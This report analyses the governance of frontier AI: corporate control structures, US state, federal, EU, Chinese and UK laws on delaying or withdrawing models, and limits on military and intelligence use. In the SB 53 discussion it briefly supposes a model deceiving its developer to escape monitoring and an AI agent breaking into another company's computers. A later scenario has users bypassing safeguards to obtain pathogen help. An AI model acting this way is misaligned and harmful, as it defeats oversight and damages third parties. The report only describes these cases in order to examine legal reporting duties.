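Federal securities law may matter more, because it covers what a company says. People who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood, without having to show that Anthropic meant to deceive them. If Anthropic had described safety tests that it did not carry out, and the shares fell when this came out, investors would have a reasonable case. If the shares fell because Anthropic delayed a model, their case would be weak, since the company had warned them that it might do so.

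This could make safety claims more accurate, but it could also make them vaguer. A company's lawyers will prefer "we may delay" to "we will delay if a test shows the following result", because investors can check the second statement and sue over it. Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary is probably too general to support a lawsuit.

### Companies under founder control

At Alphabet, Google's parent, Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold just over half the shareholder votes. Google DeepMind is a division of Alphabet, and its leaders answer to Alphabet's management. Advertising and cloud computing pay for DeepMind's research, so Alphabet can afford to hold back a model more easily than OpenAI. But if management wants to release a model, DeepMind has no outside body to appeal to.

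Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds about 60 percent of its votes, according to Webull, so other shareholders cannot outvote him. For years, Meta resisted activist shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the same issue.

xAI began as a public benefit corporation and gave up that status in 2024. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June, in an offering that kept power concentrated in Musk's hands. A director who wanted to delay one of xAI's models would have to persuade the man who controls the vote on that director's seat.

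| Company | Who elects the board | Who can stop a release | Who can overrule that | Whether anyone has used the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation's board | The chief executive, the company's board, or the Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board, which can change the committee's authority after notifying California | No publicly known case of the committee halting a release against management's wishes |
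| Anthropic | The Trust elects four directors; shareholders elect three, with 50.1% of the votes held by the founders | The chief executive or the board | The Trust, by replacing its directors; founders and employees together can overrule the Trust | The Trust has elected directors, but is not known to have removed any over a release |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, with just over half the votes held by Page and Brin | Google's management or Alphabet's board | Page and Brin, by replacing directors | No publicly known case involving an AI model |
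| Meta | Shareholders, with about 60% of the votes held by Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg or the board | Zuckerberg, by replacing directors | Meta has resisted shareholders over children's safety |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, with power concentrated in Musk | Musk or SpaceX's board | Musk, through his votes | No publicly known case of the board overruling him |

### Whether structure changes decisions

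Companies with different owners have mostly made similar safety decisions, which suggests that these arrangements don't strongly affect those decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave themselves room to relax safeguards if a rival did, although a trust helps to choose Anthropic's board and a charity chooses OpenAI's. In the spring of 2025 Google and OpenAI both released models without a full safety report. In 2026 OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and Anthropic delayed its next ones.

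The companies face similar pressures, which may explain much of this. They compete for the same customers and researchers, and their investors overlap. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI and bought shares in Anthropic's private sale. Google competes with Anthropic, rents computers to it and owns a stake in it worth more than $100 billion, so Google profits when Anthropic releases a successful model.

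Meta and xAI, which are controlled by their founders, received worse grades than OpenAI and Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index. But Google DeepMind, whose parent also has controlling founders, scored close to OpenAI, so founder control can't fully explain the grades. Cautious founders may also choose structures that restrain them, in which case the structure is a result of their caution, not its cause. Five companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

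How a company is owned and controlled probably matters more after it makes a decision than before. If a company with ordinary voting delayed its best model and its shares fell by 30 percent, angry investors could replace the directors to get the model released. They could not do this at Anthropic or OpenAI, or at Meta, where Zuckerberg's votes would protect a delay as well as they protected his resistance to activists. Founder control protects a founder's decisions whether they are cautious or careless. OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust are meant to deal with careless founders, but neither has publicly had to do so.

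Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the OpenAI nonprofit's control was "illusory because there is no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values" on the business. He overlooks the nonprofit board's dismissal of the chief executive in November 2023, although that attempt failed within days.

Defenders of these structures say that a veto can work without anyone using it, because executives avoid proposing what they expect the committee to reject. Suppose OpenAI's managers could launch a model in March, or finish more tests and launch it in June. A March launch would earn $300 million more than a June launch. If the committee halted it, the model would come out in August and earn $200 million less than a June launch. The managers should wait for June if they think the chance of a halt is above 60 percent. At 70 percent, trying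 for March would earn $50 million less on average than waiting, so they would wait and the committee would not have to vote.

The argument is sound, but it depends on managers believing that the committee might say no. If they put the chance at 5 percent, they will try for March and nearly always get it. Outsiders can't tell a committee that managers fear from one that approves everything, because they don't see either halt a release. Kolter has declined to say whether his committee has ever stopped a release, citing the confidentiality of its work. OpenAI could make the defenders' case much easier to check by publishing how often the committee has asked for more tests or a later date, which wouldn't reveal anything sensitive about the models.

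## 2023 to 2026: laws that let a government delay or withdraw a model

OpenAI's committee and Anthropic's Trust are part of the companies whose decisions they check. A government could hold a similar power from outside and use it before release, as with drug approval, or afterwards, as with a product recall. The legislatures of California and New York each passed a ban on releasing dangerous models, but the governor blocked it in both states. The American laws that were enacted mostly let officials demand information and impose fines.

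### The 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). A cluster of 25,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. Probably no released model had reached the threshold when Biden signed the order. He set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

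Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do dangerous things. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which also lets the government gather information from industry. He did not claim the power to block or delay a release, so a company could have reported an alarming test result and released the model the next day.

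Officials would still have learned of a danger from the reports while they had time to use other powers. But a president can rescind an executive order at any time. Commerce proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 and had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### The bill that would have banned dangerous releases

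California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the legislature passed that August, went much further. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. The developer could not have released the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage.

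The ban also covered any use beyond training and testing, so a company could not have withheld a dangerous model from customers while letting its own engineers use it for other work. Most later laws barely address this kind of internal deployment.

The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction (an order to stop), and a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable. He could also have sought penalties if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent after that. For a model whose training compute cost $500 million, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million.

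He might not have known in time to sue. Developers had up to 30 days after they started using or selling a model to send him their first statement of compliance. Any earlier warning would have had to come from an employee, whom the bill protected, or from a safety incident report, which was due within 72 hours.

The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, presented it as holding companies to tests they had already promised to do. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. OpenAI opposed it and said that rules on national security should be federal. Anthropic had asked legislators to focus on punishing harm rather than policing precautions before any harm occurred. After legislators partly adopted this approach in August, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

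Many opponents worried about open weights. A developer would have had to consider what other people might do with modified copies, and critics said this would scare companies away from publishing models at all. The final bill partly addressed this complaint by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, but the release ban still covered modified copies. That seems right to me in principle, since nobody can recall published weights, though it would have made publishing them riskier for the developer.

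Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, when smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

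The point about small models is fair, but it supports covering more models. The point about risky settings works for a model that decides who gets a loan but less well for weapons, because someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask an ordinary chatbot. Wiener replied that the companies now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported.

### What California passed instead

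Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model by the same 10^26 operations, so his objection to size thresholds can't fully explain why he vetoed the first bill and signed the second. The larger difference between the bills is that SB 53 contains no ban on release.

The law took effect in January 2026. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a model. Google published weeks after releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, a delay the law now prohibits. These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule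 they choose.

Under SB 53, a company now violates the law if it doesn't follow its own framework. This gives some legal force to promises that were previously voluntary, but the company still writes them and can change them if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and nothing in SB 53 prevented this.

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. If a three-month delay would cost a company $2 billion, the maximum fine for one violation would be one two-thousandth of that. SB 53 provides for injunctions to protect whistleblowers but not to stop a release. California's general law against unfair competition lets the attorney general ask a court to halt unlawful business practices, and he could arguably use it against a release that broke the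 company's framework. That argument would be new, and a company could avoid it by writing a vaguer framework.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If an AI agent broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone, its developer might therefore not have to report it.

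### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill contained a ban much like the one in SB 1047, and the attorney general could have asked a court to enforce it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. She said it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers would indeed have struggled to know how much testing made a risk reasonable. The legislature could have defined the standard more precisely, but the amendments Hochul signed in March 2026 dropped the ban instead. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

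Under the final law, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This resembles a licence requirement, but the statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the law gives officials no ground for rejecting a company because its model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

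New York's law improves on California's in smaller ways. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules requiring further reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026, with most of the duties in New York's law and the same maximum fines. It also requires an annual independent audit starting in 2028, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes as a first. In the Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the company may not hold a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, while the state and the public get a redacted report.

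The auditor checks whether the company followed the law and its own framework. A company with a weak framework could pass while releasing a dangerous model, and an annual report might arrive months after the release. The audits should still make it harder for companies to claim they ran tests that they didn't, since outsiders currently have little way to detect such false claims.

California then passed two laws about AI auditors, which Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system in which companies can ask independent organizations to assess their AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reported. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January, according to a California State Senate press release.

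### Washington and the states

Some Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December Trump signed an order that suggested several ways to attack these laws, such as having the Federal Trade Commission challenge them as unconstitutional or in conflict with federal rules, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. A president can't repeal a state law by order. Congress has to pass a statute that overrides it, or a court has to strike it down. The laws in California, New York and Illinois were still standing in the autumn of 2026.

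California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The state therefore can't use the law to limit what the Pentagon does with a model.

Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, asks companies to let the government examine new models for 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, such as infrastructure operators. An earlier outline suggested 90 days. Agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers. Companies can refuse, and the order explicitly rules out licences and preclearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The White House Accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, is also voluntary.

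The Congressional Research Service warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the review could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part or the 30 days were too short. It also contrasted the review with the administration's other approach, an export control directive that had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives the clearest power of any of these Western laws to take a model off the market. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses "systemic risk". The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, which may be well before release.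 It must also test the model, reduce its risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents.

Companies have had these duties since August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market by then. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, in three steps:

1. It can demand documents and information.
2. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert.
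3. It can require the company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Officials can negotiate with the company before the last step, and the Commission can close the case by making the company's commitments binding. The Act calls the final measures "requests", but a company that refuses one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. The same limit applies to fines for withholding information or access. The company can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

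The Commission can order a reduction in risk only if its evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". The Act lists withdrawal separately and requires only that it be necessary and appropriate. A court might well expect the same evidence for withdrawal, since it is more drastic.

The Act doesn't require approval before release, and it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. The Commission would therefore struggle to block a first release or to stop a model that a company uses only internally. The Act also exempts military and national security uses.

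The Commission's main formal steps on general-purpose models have been preparatory. In July 2025 it issued guidelines and received a code of practice from independent experts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. As of December 2026, the Commission is not publicly known to have used its new powers to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, or to fine anyone over one. It opened a formal investigation involving xAI's Grok in January 2026, but did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

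On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, and restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy information and age checks. The authority was concerned with privacy and children, not catastrophic risk, but it had the power to stop the service immediately.

### China and the United Kingdom

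China requires something close to permission to launch a model. Since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, if it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, officials review the model before its public launch. Baidu showed its chatbot Ernie to invited users in March 2023 but waited for approval before opening it to everyone on 31 August. The regulator can also order a company to suspend a service. More than 300 services had registered by early 2025.

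This power can delay a profitable product, but officials use it largely to control content. Companies test whether a model produces politically forbidden, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful answers. A model could pass these tests and still be good at hacking. The rules also exempt research and internal use, as long as the model isn't offered to the public.

The UK has no frontier AI law. Its government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the autumn of 2026. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release by agreement with the companies. It probably knows more about unreleased models than most regulators do, but it can't order a company to delay a release.

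| Law or policy | Trigger | Who decides | Power to stop a model | Maximum penalty | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 | Training above 10^26 operations | Commerce Department | None | None specific to a release | Rescinded January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | A court, at the attorney general's request | Before or after release | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost | Vetoed |
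| California SB 53 | Missing report, false statement or broken framework | A court, at the attorney general's request | None stated | $1 million per violation | In force; no publicly known fine |
| New York RAISE Act | Much as in SB 53, plus a missing registration | A court for most violations; the new state office for registration | None on safety grounds | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
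| Illinois SB 315 | Breach of reporting or audit duties | Attorney general brings the case | None on safety grounds in the Senate's text | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A company seeks an assessment; an auditor registers | Independent assessors; the state sets standards | None over a release | None for declining an SB 813 assessment | Signed September 2026 |
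| US order of June 2026 | Advanced hacking ability | Company chooses whether to take part | None | None for refusing | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act | Breach of duties or systemic risk | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No publicly known restriction or withdrawal |
| China's 2023 rules | Public launch of a covered service | Cyberspace Administration | Before launch, or by suspension | Depends on the law broken | Hundreds of registrations |
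| UK | Voluntary testing | Company | None under a frontier AI law | None | Tests by agreement |

### A failed test one week before launch

Suppose an American company plans to release a model in December 2026. A week before the release, its testers find that users can bypass the safeguards and get expert help making a pathogen. The chief executive decides to launch anyway.

In California, a safety employee could warn the attorney general, and the company could not legally punish them for it. The failed test would not be a reportable incident. The attorney general could demand an explanation, warn the company that a false safety report would be illegal, and perhaps try the unfair competition argument in court. If the company's framework forbade the release, he could seek a fine of up to $1 million after it happened. Under SB 1047, he could have asked a judge for an emergency order that week,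 using the employee's test results as evidence.

New York and Illinois could not act under their new laws, which would not yet be in force. A year later they could check the company's registration and reports but still couldn't order it to wait on safety grounds. An Illinois auditor might criticize the launch in 2028 or afterwards if the company had broken its framework.

Federal officials might already have the model if the company had joined the voluntary review, though the review tests for hacking ability and could miss the pathogen problem. They could urge the company to wait. The Commerce Department could consider an export control directive, but that would depend on a different law and might be challenged in court.

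The European Commission could ask for the test results on Tuesday, but the company would probably launch before officials finished an evaluation. The Commission could then seek restrictions or a withdrawal in Europe. The company might avoid this by launching in the United States first. China's regulator could refuse to register the model for public use, but that would matter little to a company that didn't plan to offer it in China. The AI Security Institute in London could repeat the test and warn ministers if the company had given it access.

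The employee's fastest way to stop the launch would still be to go through the company. The Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, or the board at Anthropic, could halt it that week without going to court.

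## 2012 to January 2026: limits on military and intelligence use

Laws that let a government delay or withdraw a model mostly exempt its own military and intelligence agencies. The exemption in the EU's AI Act covers systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company does the work. If an army lends such a system to the police to investigate ordinary crime, the Act applies.

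Other laws require military commanders to distinguish combatants from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that these rules already cover autonomous weapons. In the United States, the Constitution and several statutes limit surveillance. A president can't cancel any of these laws with a memorandum, but nearly all of them predate software that can choose a target or read a million people's records. The limits written specifically for AI were mostly policies that the government could withdraw or conditions that suppliers attached to their products.

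### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

In November 2012 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued Directive 3000.09. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected. Neither definition depends on AI, so a simple radar-triggered gun can be autonomous, and a drone that uses a lot of AI may not be if its pilot decides every shot.

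Both kinds of weapon must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Pentagon has never defined "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on these weapons, US officials explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to control it by hand.

Suppose a commander launches a drone that searches ten square kilometres for half an hour and attacks any air-defence radar it recognizes. The commander has chosen the area, the time limit and the type of target, but doesn't know which radar the drone will hit. If only the enemy operates radars there, this could well be appropriate. Sending the same drone over a city to hunt for men with rifles would be much harder to justify, because some of them might be policemen or guards. The directive doesn't explicitly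 forbid this, so the reviewers would have to decide.

Three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts: the under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman review its testing, its safeguards against failure and the lawyers' opinion. Nobody outside the department has a vote at either stage. Since the 2023 revision, a working group from several Pentagon offices has supported these reviews, according to Breaking Defense.

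Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. DefenseScoop (2023) lists several defensive systems, including supervised ones that protect a base from a sudden mass of missiles that people might be too slow to stop. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) excludes cyber weapons altogether. Senior officials can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", a loophole that the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic criticized, partly because the public sees little of the process.

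The directive is therefore a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, not a ban on them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the directive doesn't require a "human in the loop", but called the senior review "incredibly rigorous". Such a review can discourage weak proposals even if it never rejects one. The 2023 revision added the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, but one official described it to DoD ManTech as "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the United States could keep developing these weapons as long as it followed existing law and its own procedures.

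The senior review also doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. If a program proposes 300 targets during an officer's eight-hour shift, the officer has 96 seconds to review each one. Because the officer still makes every decision, the software isn't an autonomous weapon, no matter how little the officer can check. Frontier models are better suited to recommending targets than to steering missiles.

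The secretary of defense can rewrite the directive. Congress requires him to report any change within 30 days but does not require him to keep the policy. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, but no new version was publicly known by December. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon which safeguards would protect civilians in countries that host American forces. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions because nobody could agree on what an autonomous weapon was.

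The Pentagon was already moving towards more autonomy in other documents. In April 2026 the military revised its targeting doctrine to envisage "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which relayed Bloomberg's reporting. The doctrine also warned of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human was always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but the directive does not require it.

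In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, reported on how well the Pentagon follows its softer policies. It reviewed ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four said their requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's 2021 tenets for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most projects had taken at least initial steps toward following the tenets, and some were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, but the division responsible for teaching the tenets had filled only three of its ten authorized posts.

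### The 2024 list of prohibited uses

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25, which told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and under common rules. An accompanying framework regulated three categories of use, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*: prohibited uses, "high-impact" uses and uses affecting federal personnel. Agencies could not use AI to:

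- track or profile people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits
- infer someone's emotions from personal data without a lawful and justified reason
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, politics or similar traits from biometric data alone
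- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader
- remove human control from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

Some of these prohibitions added little. Agencies were already barred from unlawfully suppressing speech, and the word "solely" meant that an agency could still track a protester if it could cite a second reason. The rules on casualty estimates, intelligence reports and nuclear weapons added more, because existing law didn't clearly impose them. The list didn't include autonomous weapons or the mass analysis of purchased data.

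The list lasted less than 20 months. On 5 June 2026 Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", almost certainly including the framework. The new memorandum forbids agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", though the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance. EPIC, a privacy group, complained that agencies got little information on how to protect civil liberties in practice. Trump also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex, so some of the old prohibitions may survive in text the public can't read.

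Congress has also given the nuclear rule some support. In the defence act for 2025, it declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions requires positive human actions. A president can't revoke that statement, but it includes no penalty for ignoring it.

### Analysing data the government already has

American surveillance law mostly regulates how an agency obtains information. It places far fewer limits on what the agency may infer from information it obtained lawfully, which is where AI makes the most difference.

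In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. A 1986 statute also stops phone companies from voluntarily giving customers' records to the government. But many apps also collect location data, which data brokers sell. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought such data and did not believe it needed a warrant. The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether these purchases require one. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for many such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

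Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. Analysts may search these communications for information about a particular American under procedures that a special court approves. A proposal to require a warrant for most of these searches failed in the House in April 2024 in a 212–212 tie.

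For most other intelligence data, agencies follow Executive Order 12333 of 1981 and procedures approved by the attorney general. For an authorized mission, the Pentagon's procedures let intelligence staff collect publicly available information about Americans, including anything the public can buy. Limits on keeping and sharing the data still apply. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights, with exceptions that include authorized law enforcement. All these rules still apply when an agency has a model run the search, but the agency generally doesn't need new permission to use one.

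Suppose an intelligence agency buys a month of location records for a million phones, without names.

1. On most nights, 200 of the phones are in the same apartment building.
2. On weekdays, one of those 200 is at a particular law firm.
3. The firm's website names its staff, and a public property record lists one of them as an owner in that building. The phone is almost certainly hers.
4. That month the phone also went to a cancer clinic three times, a mosque every Friday and a newspaper reporter's home twice.

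The agency can now guess the woman's illness and religion, and that she may be a reporter's source. In the government's view, it needed no warrant for any of the records. Medical privacy rules bind her clinic but usually not the broker who sold her phone's location. The agency would need an authorized reason to collect and use the data, and the Privacy Act might stop it from keeping a note about the mosque. But no judge would have to approve combining the records.

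Until recently, cost protected her better than the law did. If an analyst needs two hours to do this for one person, doing it for a million people would take 2 million hours, or about a year's work for 1,000 analysts. If a model can do it for 10 cents a person, doing it for a million people costs $100,000.

Courts have begun to consider what can be learned from records in combination. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against Baltimore's police, who had photographed the city from aircraft and could use the images to reconstruct people's movements. Photographing a street from the air is ordinarily lawful, but the court held that accessing the accumulated images was a search. A judge could apply the same reasoning to the woman's phone, though the government would argue that buying a commercial product is different from collecting images through a police programme, as Baltimore did.

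### Promises between states

On 16 November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to be planning otherwise, so they gave up little by agreeing. It is a political statement with no inspections, and either government can abandon it without breaking a treaty.

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single country can block a new protocol. A review conference in December 2021 ended without new rules after Russia, India and the United States, among others, doubted the need for a treaty (newstes.ru, *В ООН прервали переговоры о регулировании автономного оружия*, 2021, citing Reuters).

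The next review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of that year. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

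Under the compromise, government experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument before the conference, so the compromise is more than a promise to keep talking, but it doesn't restrict any weapon yet.

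Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it in a forum that doesn't require consensus, as other governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons would bind the countries that signed it and might embarrass the rest, but the countries most likely to build the weapons could stay out.

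The table separates binding rules from those that a government or company can withdraw.

| Limit | Legal force | Who can remove it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Binding on states | No state alone | Mainly each state's own military and courts |
| Fourth Amendment | Binding | Only a constitutional amendment, though courts can narrow it | Judges, if someone affected can sue or challenge the evidence |
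| Surveillance statutes | Binding | Congress | Judges, inspectors general and Congress |
| Directive 3000.09 | Internal policy | The secretary of defense | The Pentagon |
| 2024 framework | Internal policy | The president, who rescinded it in June 2026 | The agencies, while it lasted |
| US-China nuclear statement | Political promise | Either government | Nobody |
| UN instrument on autonomous weapons | None yet | Any member can block a binding protocol | Nobody yet |
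| Supplier's usage terms | Binding if the contract includes them | Supplier and customer, by agreeing new terms | The supplier, by suing or perhaps by withdrawing service |

### What suppliers refused, and then accepted

Suppliers' terms were sometimes the strictest of these limits. The best-known refusal was Google's, over Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to identify people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the AI. In 2018 several thousand employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen reportedly resigned. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract. Days later it published its AI principles, which ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

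Google's employees had no formal say over the contract, but they prevailed. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million to Google at first, though executives had hoped for far more. In October Google also dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles. That was potentially a much larger sacrifice, but Google also lacked some of the required government certifications and might not have won.

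The Pentagon continued Maven after Google withdrew. Palantir, a data analysis company that works closely with the military, became a main supplier, and by 2025 the ceiling on its Maven contract was about $1.3 billion.

The other refusals weakened once several companies had useful models to sell. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted "military and warfare" from its list of banned uses. It still prohibited using its models to develop weapons or harm people, and said it wanted to allow national security work such as cyber defence. That November, Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies, and Anthropic began offering Claude to them through Palantir and Amazon. In December OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, to improve defences against drones.

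When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they reportedly obtained a promise that Google would never use their technology for military purposes. In May 2024, about 200 DeepMind employees asked the company to end its military contracts, without success. Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the explanation, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help to support national security.

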